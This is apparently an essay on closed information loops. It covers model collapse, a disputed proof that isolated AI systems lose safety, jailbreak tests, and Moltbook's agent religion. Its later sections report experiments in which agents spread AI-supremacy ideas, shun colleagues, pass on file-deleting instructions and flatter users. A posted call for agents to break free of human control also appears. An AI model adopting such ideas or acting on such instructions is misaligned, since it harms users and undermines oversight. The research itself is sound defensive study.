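The claim that violence requires isolation is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as isolation. Violence clearly does not require physical distance. Heaven's Gate rented a house near San Diego. The Order of the Solar Temple recruited prosperous, well-educated people at public lectures in Europe and Canada, and 74 of its members and former members died in murders and suicides between 1994 and 1997. MOVE, a radical group in Philadelphia that Taylor and Struve count as violent, let its members come and go. If we also count secrecy, distrust of outsiders and sieges, we can find some kind of isolation in almost every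 case. But then the claim is nearly impossible to disprove, because anyone who plans a murder has to keep it secret from somebody. Outsiders can also attack a group that is not isolated at all.

The view that best fits the evidence is that something other than isolation pushes a group towards violence, such as a doctrine that presents death as rescue, a leader who is afraid of exposure, or an attack. Isolation then removes people who might have slowed the group down, such as a teacher who sees a starving child or a lawyer who finds that a blood test never took place. This explains why the Hutterites could remain peaceful with little outside contact, since little was pushing them towards violence, and why contact did so little to stop Heaven's Gate, whose members disregarded it.

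Isolation may sometimes be a symptom as well. A group that has given up on the outside world tends to withdraw from it and to stop caring about the people in it, so withdrawal and indifference would go together even if withdrawal did no harm. Aum withdrew further after its leaders had murders to hide. To tell how far isolation is a cause and how far it is a symptom, researchers would have to list groups with similar doctrines before anyone knew how they would end, record how isolated each one was, and follow them for decades. Nobody has done this, and because roughly one group in a hundred turns violent, they would need to follow several hundred groups to see more than a handful of cases.

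## AI models trained on their own outputs

Researchers can experiment with closed information loops in AI models in ways they cannot with religious groups. They can train a model, have it produce text or images, train the next model on that output, and then repeat the process with some outside data mixed in. These experiments are narrower in scope than a study of Jonestown because the models have no leader and no enemies, so they show the effects of a closed information loop by itself.

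### Sample, refit, repeat

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers train successive generations of models on the outputs of earlier ones. Each new model is trained on a finite sample of an earlier model's output. The sample leaves out some of what the earlier model could have produced, and the new model is unlikely to learn what is missing.

Rare cases disappear first. If a fact turns up in only 1 sentence in 1,000 and a model produces 100 sentences, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them contains it, whereas a fact that turns up in 1 sentence in 5 is almost certain to appear. If the next model learns how common things are by counting, it gives the missing fact a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how a loop like this, without fresh data, ends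 with all the probability on a single outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the survivor equals its share at the start, so a view that makes up a tenth of the original text would become the only view in about one loop in ten and vanish from the other nine.

Real language models do more than count, so they can sometimes produce a sentence that was not in their training data. But they are biased towards what is common. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that the usual ways of generating text favour likely word sequences. Even a model that matched human writing perfectly would therefore produce too much of the ordinary and too little of the unusual.

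The loss is easy to calculate for a bell curve. Each generation is a new curve fitted to n numbers drawn from the previous one. Its centre is the average of those numbers, and its variance is their average squared distance from that centre. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the previous curve's centre, so the expected variance is (1 − 1/n) times the previous variance. With n = 100, the variance falls by 1 per cent per generation on average, leaving about 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100) after 100 generations.

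Suppose that 10 of the 100 numbers in every generation come from the original curve. If the current model's variance is a fraction v of the original, the next model's is on average a fraction 0.99 × (0.9v + 0.1), ignoring any drift of the centre. These are equal when v is 0.099/0.109, so the variance settles near 91 per cent of the original.

| Generation | No real data | 1 real number in 100 | 10 real numbers in 100 |
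|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 50 | 61% | 68% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 56% | 91% |
| Limit | 0% | 50% | 91% |

The limit depends almost entirely on how many real numbers enter each generation, rather than on their share of the sample. With k real numbers it is close to k/(k + 1), so 10 real numbers in 1,000 would give about the same limit as 10 in 100.

A typical run does worse than the averages in the table, because a few runs stay wide by luck and pull them up. Half of the runs with no real data end below about 13 per cent after 100 generations, and by then the centre has typically moved about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it began. A loop left alone therefore narrows around a point set by chance, and that point differs between loops with the same start. This is a kind of drift but not escalation, because nothing in the loop favours extreme values, which are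 the first to disappear.

Statisticians can remove the average shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis (Ott, 2025), proves that the variance in almost every run still falls to zero unless the samples grow fast enough, even though the average over all runs stays at 100 per cent of its original value. If the sample in the example started at 100 and doubled in every generation, the total loss of variance would be only about 2 per cent, however long the loop ran.

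### Replacing the old data or adding to it

Ott credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with formalising the term "model collapse". They trained models repeatedly on synthetic data (data produced by a model) and found that rare patterns faded early, while average performance still looked stable. Later the outputs became narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases the models produced nonsense and lost abilities.

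Many of the early experiments threw away the real data after the first generation. Critics called this unrealistic, since developers usually keep their existing data and add to it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that Meta trained the first three versions of Llama on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The difference between replacing old training data and adding to it is large. Ott calculates it for linear regression, in which a model estimates the coefficients of a formula from noisy examples. With ten coefficients and batches of 111 examples, if each synthetic batch replaces the one before, the expected error in units of the noise is 0.1 after one generation, 1 after ten and 10 after a hundred, and it keeps growing. If every batch stays in the training set, the expected error stays below 0.17, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data and its mistakes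 move the estimate less. The first batch, which comes from the correct formula, is only 1 per cent of the data by the hundredth generation, but it still helps keep the estimate from drifting.

There is some evidence that the same holds for language models. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on its own answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. When synthetic data completely replaced the real data, a standard measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point was about 0.014 times the square of the number of generations. When 1 per cent of the data stayed real, the measure levelled off at 0.16, and with 5 per cent at 0.04. These measurements deserve more weight than the accompanying theorem, because the proof sketch assumes that the fitted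 variance is correct on average, but the method it names produces a variance that is too small. The theorem's limit depends on the number of real examples, as in the bell-curve example, so "1 per cent is enough" can't be a general rule.

Other researchers warn that as little as 1 per cent *synthetic* data can cause collapse. The findings seem to conflict because researchers define collapse differently, and Ott notes that at least eight definitions are in use. Some researchers mean that errors grow without limit, others that the variance goes to zero, and a model can fall short of one trained on clean data without doing either. Xie and Hu report that researchers generally regard collapse as irreversible, which is true when no outside data enters the loop. However, developers can recover from collapse if someone has kept the original data. In the bell-curve example, adding 10 real numbers per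 generation would bring a variance of 37 per cent back to about 85 per cent within 20 generations.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that image quality declines quickly when image models are trained on their own outputs, while variance usually takes an extremely large number of generations to fall to a negligible level. Variance may therefore be the wrong measure to track in these models. The researchers trained an image generator on 32,768 small photographs, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's pictures. The early models produced new images, but within several generations the models could only copy pictures from their training sets, because the generated pictures had bunched into tight clusters that were easy to memorise. With only 1,024 initial photographs, the copying began in the first generation. Choosing more varied pictures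 for each new training set slowed the shift to copying.

Keeping old data in the training set stops most of the drift, but like the encyclopedia at Jonestown, that data contains no information about anything that happened after it was compiled.

### Outside verification

Developers can also have a person or a better model check synthetic data before they train on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a verifier that only answers yes or no to each item. They find that with a good verifier, a model can improve instead of declining. Discarding implausible items removes some of the random error that accumulates in a closed loop, but it also introduces any systematic error the verifier has.

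They prove for linear regression that the model eventually settles on whatever the verifier believes. Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier believes 1, the model starts at −3, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between model and verifier. The model moves to −2.2, then −1.56, and after six rounds it is at −0.05, close to the truth. It then passes the truth and continues towards 1. Someone who watched only the first six rounds would conclude that the method worked. A verifier with a fixed view at least gives the model a stopping point, which the leader who always stayed one step ahead of his followers never gave them.

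Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the tenth that the verifier rated most realistic. The best result scored 21.17 on a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. This was close to the 17.56 scored by a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images, and much of the improvement came from the information it had learned from them. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined.

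In a further test, a small language model summarised news stories and was trained on the 12.5 per cent of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds. Without the filter, the scores fluctuated around their starting point. So an unfiltered loop doesn't always produce a visible collapse, at least not in 15 rounds of one narrow task.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried to slow the loss without any judge. A language model normally learns from every word in its training text, but they made the training program ignore any word to which the model already gave a very high probability, for instance over 90 per cent, because models are unusually confident about text they wrote themselves. They then fine-tuned small models through six stages in which the share of real data fell from 100 to about 15 per cent. The models could be trained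 on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to fail. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because in a bell-curve test, setting it too low could make the variance grow without limit.

### What laboratories do with synthetic data

Developers now use synthetic data deliberately, partly because they are running out of unused human writing. According to Yi and colleagues, they rarely use it unfiltered. They screen text with grammar checkers or a second language model, and images with human reviewers or programs trained to spot fakes. Yi and colleagues describe this accept-or-reject filtering as a basic part of modern training and cite DeepSeek-Coder, a Chinese coding model, as an example. Where answers can be checked mechanically, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can also reward the model directly for correct ones.

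This evidence doesn't show how much synthetic text goes into any particular commercial model, but it suggests that the fully closed training loop of the early experiments is rare in practice. The quality of the outside check varies with the subject, though. Code can be run against tests, but an essay on a moral question can't, and its judge may be a model trained on much the same text as the model that wrote it. Agreement between the two is then weak evidence, for the same reason that a check partner's agreement was at Heaven's Gate.

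Some synthetic data also gets into training sets by accident, because people post it on the web and developers collect it later. Xie and Hu list watermarks, hidden signals that identify machine-written material, as a way to filter it out, but few developers have adopted them.

Filtering by content can also fail to stop a trait from passing between models. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce data that had nothing to do with owls. Another copy of the same original model acquired the preference when fine-tuned on that data, even though the researchers had filtered the data first. The preference did not transfer when the two models came from different original models.

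### A claimed proof that isolated systems become unsafe

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues argue that a society of AI agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and constant safety. If the agents keep learning from one another and nothing comes in from outside, they say, safety must decay. Their claim is the closest thing to a theorem that isolation is dangerous.

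Their definition of isolation is precise. They write Θ for the state of the system, meaning the weights of all its models, and π\* for the ideal distribution of outputs by human standards of safety. A system is isolated if

P(Θ at round t+1 | Θ at round t, π\*) = P(Θ at round t+1 | Θ at round t).

Once you know an isolated system's present state, knowing what people consider safe does not help you predict its next state any better. Human standards can affect the system only through what its starting state already contains.

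A photocopy of a photocopy can't contain more of the original than the first copy did. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, sets a similar limit on mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by observing another. If the system's next state depends on human standards only through its present state, the mutual information between human standards and the system cannot increase from one round to the next.

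That part of the argument is sound, but the inequality allows the information to stay the same. A computer file is usually still identical after a thousand copies. The inequality therefore rules out improvement from within but does not establish decay. Another problem is that mutual information is useful only when both quantities are uncertain, and Wang and colleagues define human standards as one fixed distribution. The mutual information between a fixed quantity and anything else is zero, so their inequality reduces to zero being no greater than zero. They could repair this by treating the standards as uncertain. Even then, information about safety would not guarantee safe behaviour, because a system could have complete information about the rules and still break them.

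Wang and colleagues need an assumption beyond isolation to derive decay. They consider a kind of safe output that has become so rare that samples often miss it. If an answer comes up once in 1,000 outputs, for example, a sample of 1,000 misses it about 37 per cent of the time. They assume that whenever a sample contains neither the answer nor anything near it, the answer's probability shrinks by a fixed proportion, apart from a small added term. This is reasonable for a model that learns by counting. For a language model it is an empirical guess, since training on one kind of text often changes how the model handles quite different text, and Wang and colleagues do not specify which outputs count as near. Because of the added term, the assumption also allows the probability to settle above zero, for example at 1 in 1,000 if the shrinkage is 10 per cent and the added term is 0.0001.

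Wang and colleagues' set-up also permits a counterexample, because it allows the system to filter its outputs by an internal rule before training on them. If 95 per cent of the outputs are safe and the filter removes half of the unsafe ones, safe outputs make up 97.4 per cent of the training data. After another round they make up 98.7 per cent, provided that the new models reproduce their data faithfully and the filter keeps working. Wang and colleagues can reply that the safe outputs may still lose variety, which their measure counts as moving away from human standards. But by that measure, a system that came to answer every question with the same harmless sentence would be getting less safe, which isn't what most people mean by "safe".

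One of the remedies they propose raises a similar problem. They suggest periodically comparing the system with the original model and resetting it if it has drifted too far. A system could do this by itself if it kept a copy of the original model. If we count the copy as part of the system's state, the system still meets their definition of isolation, but it has a way to stay near its starting point. They might say that a system that keeps resetting is no longer evolving continuously, though they hope it could keep its useful knowledge. The Hutterites' fixed sermons work roughly like the saved copy.

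Wang and colleagues also draw an analogy with the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed physical system does not decrease, and they treat safety as a highly ordered state. The analogy is weak because they count endless repetition of one phrase as decay, although it is about as orderly as text can be, and one of their remedies is to make the agents' outputs more random.

A weaker conclusion does follow, that an isolated system can't correct an initial mistake about human standards or keep up when those standards change. It may also lose what it knows, but that has to be tested by experiment. The paper's formal corollary is close to this weaker conclusion, since it describes what "typically" happens if a loop begins to concentrate on a few outputs. The words "impossible" and "inevitable" come from the abstract and the discussion.

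### Experiments on two closed systems

Wang and colleagues built two small systems on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and ran each for 20 rounds. In the first, a questioner invented problems, a solver trained on them, and the questioner then trained on the solver's results, so the system's outputs fed back into its weights. In the second, agents discussed topics with one another and stored summaries in a memory, so their outputs fed back into the notes they worked from.

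After each round, the researchers tested the models with a jailbreak, an attack meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. They used 50 such requests and scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. In the system that changed its weights, the average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and attacks succeeded more often as the rounds went on. The model also did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The system with a memory became vulnerable to attack more slowly but lost truthfulness faster, possibly because its summaries preserved and repeated mistakes. The researchers also interpret posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as signs of the same decay.

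The decline is evidence that closed loops can damage safety, but it is hard to say how much of it isolation caused. Wang and colleagues describe no comparison run, such as the same 20 rounds with human-written examples mixed in or with an outside verifier. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety, so a system with plenty of outside data might have declined too. The starting score of 3.6 also shows that the attack worked well before the loop began, so the experiment tracks further decline in a defence that was already weak.

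### When people learn from the models

All the remedies that use fresh human data assume that the people who supply it are independent of the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, ICML 2025) questions this assumption. Models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to millions of users. Some users adopt those beliefs or become surer of them, and what they write next becomes training data. The paper suggests that this feedback could entrench existing views, reduce their variety and lock in false ones. This can happen without anyone being isolated, because the feedback runs through ordinary conversation.

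The bell-curve example shows why this would matter. With 10 real numbers in each 100, the model's variance settled at 91 per cent because the original curve never changed. Suppose instead that the real numbers come from people, and that the variance of people's views moves 5 per cent of the way towards the model's in each generation. After 100 generations, the model's variance has fallen to about 69 per cent and people's to about 74 per cent, and both are still falling. The share of human data is unchanged, but that data is no longer independent of the model, so it no longer stops the model's variance from falling. The example is too pessimistic because it gives people no other source of variety, whereas real people also learn from one another and from things that happen to them.

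Qiu and his colleagues tested the hypothesis in simulations, with language models playing the users, and in records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In the real conversations, diversity dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new versions and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but a new version may also attract different users or lead people to ask for different things, and either could reduce diversity without changing anyone's beliefs. The simulations avoid that problem, but they replace people with models, which may agree with a chatbot more readily than people do. A stronger test would follow the same people for several years, including some who rarely use a chatbot, and compare how their views change.

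## AI systems left to talk to themselves or to one another

A language model can also enter a closed information loop through its context, without any new training. The easiest way to create one is to have two copies of the same model talk to each other. After the opening message, nearly everything either copy reads is the model's own output.

### Two copies of one model

Anthropic let copies of its Claude Opus 4 model talk to one another and described the result in May 2025 in the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90 per cent of the conversations followed the same course. The copies discussed philosophy, then exchanged thanks, and finally produced mostly symbols and very few different words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.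 An attractor state is a pattern of talk that a system running on its own settles into from many different starting points.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that each copy returns its partner's tone slightly intensified. If each message is 10 per cent warmer than the one it answers, the tone after 20 messages is 6.7 times as warm as at the start and still rising, like the views of a group whose leader always stays one step ahead. If each message also falls back a fifth of the way towards the model's ordinary tone, and ordinary warmth is 1, each message's warmth is 0.88 times the last one's plus 0.2, and the conversation settles at about 1.7. The model's training, which the conversation cannot change, then sets a limit, as a small outside weight did for the group. A fallback of less than about 9 per cent would not stop the rise.

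Ko and Geiping describe the phenomenon as poorly understood, and self-feeding loops can end in other ways. In one experiment they cite, a model that kept paraphrasing its own output came to alternate between two versions of a text. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed models a blend of all the words they might produce next, instead of one chosen word. Depending on how strongly the blend favoured the likeliest words, and on a fixed change he made to the model's internal state, the loop either repeated a short phrase or wandered chaotically without settling. In one small model, 30 per cent of the settings on his most detailed map produced chaos. Jones points out that ordinary text generation is a different system, so his result doesn't show how often a chatbot would behave this way.

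### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial social and policy topics for 20 turns each. One agent supported a statement and the other opposed it, each with a short list of reasons. The two agents ran on the same model in some debates and on different models in others. A program turned each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar messages got similar lists. The researchers then subtracted the average for each topic, so that what was left reflected the manner of a message more than its subject.

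When a model debated itself, its messages started out close to those of the other models and moved towards a region of their own over the 20 turns. This also happened when the researchers gave both agents a neutral role and when they reran some of the debates.

Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence for distinct end states than they suggest. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own final messages. They take any value above one as a sign of separation, but the score cannot fall below one. If two models each end half their debates at −1 and half at 1 on a line, each has a spread of 1 and the average squared distance between them is 2. The score is then 2, even though the models are indistinguishable. Seven of the eight models scored between 1.50 and 2.39, and only Gemini Flash, at 4.08, scored well above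 2.

The repeated runs and the differences in style are better evidence. Another language model scored the style of each message from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model (0.331, compared with 0.116 for the next highest). Grok 4.1, from xAI, rebutted most and agreed least. Nvidia's Nemotron was the most intense, but it usually agreed with its partner and rarely rebutted it.

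When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated itself. The figure ranged from 68 per cent for two small OpenAI models to slightly below zero for Grok and Gemini Flash. Models differed in how far they moved toward their partners. On a scale from 0, where a model ends where it would have alone, to 1, where it ends where its partner would have alone, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation, and some other models' partners became more flattering.

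Part of the measured pull may be noise. If a model's endings vary a lot from run to run, a new run will, on average, end a little nearer the partner than the earlier one did, even if the partner has no influence, so the model would look easy to sway. Every model also moved sideways, towards neither model's usual ending, by roughly 0.8 of the distance between those endings. An averaging model like DeGroot's therefore describes these debates poorly.

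The researchers also measured each agent's stance on the topic after every turn, using a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. In neutral discussions between two copies of a model, the stances levelled off at a value typical of that model. Grok settled on the supportive side and Haiku below the midpoint, but neither kept moving towards an extreme. In debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models usually drifted towards neutrality from whichever side they started on. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement ended up more supportive of it, while Grok held a strongly supportive stance throughout.

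The models' styles converged more clearly than their opinions did, and their opinions did not steadily become more extreme. This is evidence against the idea that isolation alone makes AI systems more extreme when they talk, at least over 20 turns on ordinary policy questions. It is weaker evidence about longer conversations or more outlandish subjects. A five-point scale also can't register a stance that moves beyond 5, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it argues.

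### Pushing a loop out of its pattern

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) tested how much outside text it takes to move a loop that has settled into a pattern. Most of the testing was on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model continued its own text for 30 steps, and partway through Kaplanski inserted a passage written to look like a natural continuation. A program then sorted the final texts into clusters of similar ones.

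Two untouched runs from the same start finished in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, because a model chooses its words partly at random. A passage of about 40 tokens, or 30 words, was enough to raise this to 50 per cent, so the loop is less fragile than it would seem from the 50 per cent alone. The largest effect beyond the baseline was 32 percentage points, with a passage of 400 tokens.

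Kaplanski also checked whether a run that had moved stayed moved. The answer depended on how much of its own past the loop kept.

| Outcome at the last step | Loop keeps its latest 12,000 characters | Loop keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Still outside its original cluster | About 36% of runs at 400 tokens | About 50% at 400 tokens, 75–80% by 1,500 |
| Still in the cluster it first moved to | About 16%, at any dose up to 400 tokens | About 50% at 1,500 tokens |

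With the shorter memory, the inserted passage had usually dropped out of the context before the end of the run, and the loop returned to its own material. When Kaplanski made up a large dose of text by repeating one passage, 54 to 58 per cent of runs permanently left their original cluster, compared with 74 to 79 per cent when he joined different passages together. He suggests that the model recovers more easily from repeated text.

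Loops that overwrite their whole context at each step seemed even easier to redirect, but mostly because the software stored the inserted passage as the new context. When the model saw the passage but the software did not store it, only 12 to 32 per cent of runs moved to a different cluster.

The results come from one author and from small models made by one company, and the inserted passages were meant to steer the loop rather than to correct an error in it. The clusters also show only how similar texts are, not whether they are true. Even so, anyone using outside information to check a self-feeding system should look at its output several steps after the correction, because the correction may affect only the next reply.

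### One person and an agreeable chatbot

A person who talks to a chatbot still gets information from whatever else they read and hear, but the chatbot may add little that is new. Ko and Geiping review research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users, which researchers generally trace to training on human ratings. A 2025 study that they cite found that the resulting loss of accuracy grows over a long conversation. Other researchers found that models and people influence each other, although a model's output shifts more easily than a person's opinion. A 2026 study found that models drift away from their usual assistant manner in long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users. Someone who brings a worrying idea to such a chatbot may get the same idea back, better worded, and mistake it for a second opinion, much as a member of Heaven's Gate could with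 a check partner. But a chatbot that disagrees can be an external check. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, reports an effect of this kind. To separate the effect of a chatbot's arguments from the effect of simply chatting with it, Kaplanski proposes comparing four groups: people who have a conversation meant to influence them, people who have an ordinary chat on the same topic, people who make small talk with the chatbot, and people who use no chatbot.

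### Moltbook and its religion

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that people were meant to watch, opened on 28 January 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that prompts an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post. An agent's owner describes its personality in a file that the software loads each time. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in the first nine days.

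On 29 January an account announced that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Its followers called the religion Crustafarianism. It soon had five tenets, a lobster god and a theology in which an agent's consciousness moults as a crab does and survives through backups of its personality file. People quickly shared screenshots, along with posts about machine consciousness and the end of humanity.

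Wang and colleagues, who base their claim about isolated systems partly on Moltbook, call the religion that arose there a "consensus hallucination". In their account, one agent made up a story, no human feedback corrected it, and other agents treated it as fact because continuing a conversation takes a model less effort than contradicting it. Agents posted that they had just joined and wrote their own doctrine, until the belief became "a cultural identity shared by the entire community". If they are right, a closed information loop produced a shared delusion within days, without a leader who planned it.

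Zhang and colleagues found 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the main Crustafarian community, about 0.1 per cent of the posts and 0.2 per cent of the agents, so "entire" is an overstatement. Taking part in a joke religion is also poor evidence of belief. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data.

Moltbook was not closed either. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that a flaw in the site let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate posts that people had prompted from posts that agents had made on schedule. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's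 posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a value of 0.1, while gaps of ten minutes, one hour and 20 hours give 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Li classified 15 per cent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 55 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous back to their first posts. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and the account that founded Crustafarianism posted irregularly. The religion's share of posts fell from 0.51 per cent before a 44-hour shutdown of the site to 0.18 per cent afterwards.

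Li's method has problems. An agent may post irregularly because its owner's computer keeps crashing. Irregular timing can suggest that a person told an agent when to post, but not that the person told it what to write. Li also takes the absurd wording of the founding post as a sign of a human author, although language models readily write absurd announcements. There are two incompatible descriptions of the shutdown that Li uses to validate the method. In one, agents that people operated came back first, while in the other, agents on a timer came back before their operators did. A fad may also fade in a week whether or not anyone is prompting it.

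Other evidence also points to human involvement. Zhang and colleagues found that posting rose and fell with the working day in North America and Europe, and that 13.7 per cent of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns and duplicate posts. Li identified four accounts that wrote 32 per cent of all comments, almost all of them on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests one operator running a script.

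WinWard, one of the four accounts, wrote a post calling on agents to break free of human control, which Wang and colleagues use as their example of agents uncritically agreeing with one another. The other three accounts wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site. So some of the best-known evidence that agents drove each other to extremes probably began with posts from a bot farm. The agents that replied with approval may still have been autonomous. But Zhang and colleagues also found that 7.5 per cent of the replies to posts they classed as attacks were warnings or reports, while 4.9 per cent went along with the attack. Apart from neutral replies, the largest group, at 17 per cent, discussed the post as philosophy.

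Most agents hardly conversed. Nearly nine in ten comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and no exchange went more than four replies deep. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that the median account was active for two and a half minutes. Li estimated how quickly the features of an opening post fade as a thread goes on. About 30 per cent remained one level further down in threads started by human-influenced accounts, compared with 38 per cent in threads started by autonomous ones. These estimates come from only 267 threads, but they suggest that ideas fade rather than grow more extreme.

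Some researchers object to treating the agents as either puppets or a society. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that determine how an agent communicates and what it discusses, yet the instructions can spread from agent to agent and produce results that no single person controls. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users said they gave their agents material, direction and limits but did not control individual posts. One wanted to "see how far the agent would go". *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that agents interact less, and less deeply, than people do, but finds some of their replies substantial. Price and colleagues conclude that public records alone cannot show how much of Moltbook came from people. Their caution seems right to me for Crustafarianism in particular, though not for the bot farm.

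### Ideas that spread between agents

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested how ideas spread among AI agents under controlled conditions, where they knew each idea's content and which agent had started with it. They call an idea a "mind virus" if an agent that adopts it then passes it on to others. They used an automated search to find wordings that spread well. Two of the ideas were harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the supremacy of AI over people and of one country over others).

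In the first set of experiments, six agents shared a software project for 30 turns. The researchers gave one of them the idea and let it only send messages, while the other five had tasks to complete. At the end, the researchers told the five that their context was about to disappear and asked them to record what was important to them. An agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly promoted the idea.

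The harmless ideas spread in most of the models tested. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents whose job was to write a small program began planning a project to translate whale calls. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Both kinds of idea usually died out when the agent with the idea could reach only one other agent, which would then have had to pass it on.

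Some agents that adopted a harmful idea turned on the ones that hadn't. In one message, an agent labelled a colleague a "Hostile Artifact" and told others to purge its work. In another, an agent treated a colleague's silence as disobedience and proposed cutting it off. Unlike at Jonestown, no doctrine about traitors had built up over years. But the wording of the ideas already demanded conformity, because the search had selected wordings that spread. One idea included an instruction to log as non-compliant anyone who continued the assigned work.

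All four researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic's models did well in this comparison. The researchers tuned the harmful wordings only on Gemini 3 Flash, so the other models faced wordings that had not been adapted to them. They say they did this because earlier attempts to tune harmful wordings on Claude Haiku 4.5 always failed, which is evidence that Haiku resists them. The comparison is less informative about GPT-5.4, because they tuned no wordings on it.

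Their second set of experiments is closer to a large network of strangers. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their context, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it into its files. Infected agents then met new ones, for up to ten rounds. The number of infected agents grows if each one meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing the idea on at each meeting. When an agent had stored the idea in the file that defined its personality, p was 55 per cent, so two meetings were enough. When it had stored the idea in an ordinary file, p was 17 per cent, so it needed six meetings.

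Many ideas became milder as they travelled. Each agent reworded the message, and the default personality file's instruction to be helpful mixed with the content. A message about AI supremacy became an offer to write monitoring scripts. A claim that agents owed their existence to American civilisation became a note about the kind of server they ran on. The rate of spread did not fall, but the last agents were no longer passing on the original ideology. Only messages that told each agent to copy the text exactly kept their content over many meetings.

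No agent here kept demanding more, as the leader who stayed one step ahead of his followers did. Retelling also brought the ideas back towards the agents' usual manner.

Besides ideologies, the researchers tried four actions, ranging from creating a file containing an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Claude Haiku 4.5 never passed on a harmful ideology in these meetings, but it passed on all four actions when the text presented them as useful. The most capable models were often, but not always, more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the instructions even when they were in its own personality file, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku.

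The simplest and most effective defence was to add a paragraph to an agent's personality file warning it about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". Infection fell almost to zero, and it stayed low when the researchers searched again for wordings that could get past the warning. In many meetings, the warned agent's replies also led the infected agent to delete the idea from its own file.

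Two milder conditions also helped limit the spread. Agents with a task often worked on it without passing the idea on. Agents whose instructions described the other party as a contact on a social network treated its messages with more suspicion. This may be why the ideas spread so poorly in a small copy of Moltbook that the researchers built. The only idea that spread even moderately there relied partly on conventional malicious software. On the real site, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had succeeded on a large scale.

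Whatever the idea, the wordings that the search produced tended to mention consciousness, memory that survives deletion, resonance and signals, which are also common themes in Claude's "bliss" conversations. Most of these themes already appeared in the texts that models wrote before any selection, so they seem to come mainly from what models associate with spreading ideas. Removing them made the harmful ideas spread less well on average, but some ideas spread without them.

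Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk limited, partly because an attacker with access to one agent often has easier options. They are less confident about larger networks. Once many agents carry an idea, someone would have to reset most of them at the same time, or the others would reinfect them. An idea could also enter the training data of later models, and wiping the agents' files would then no longer remove it.

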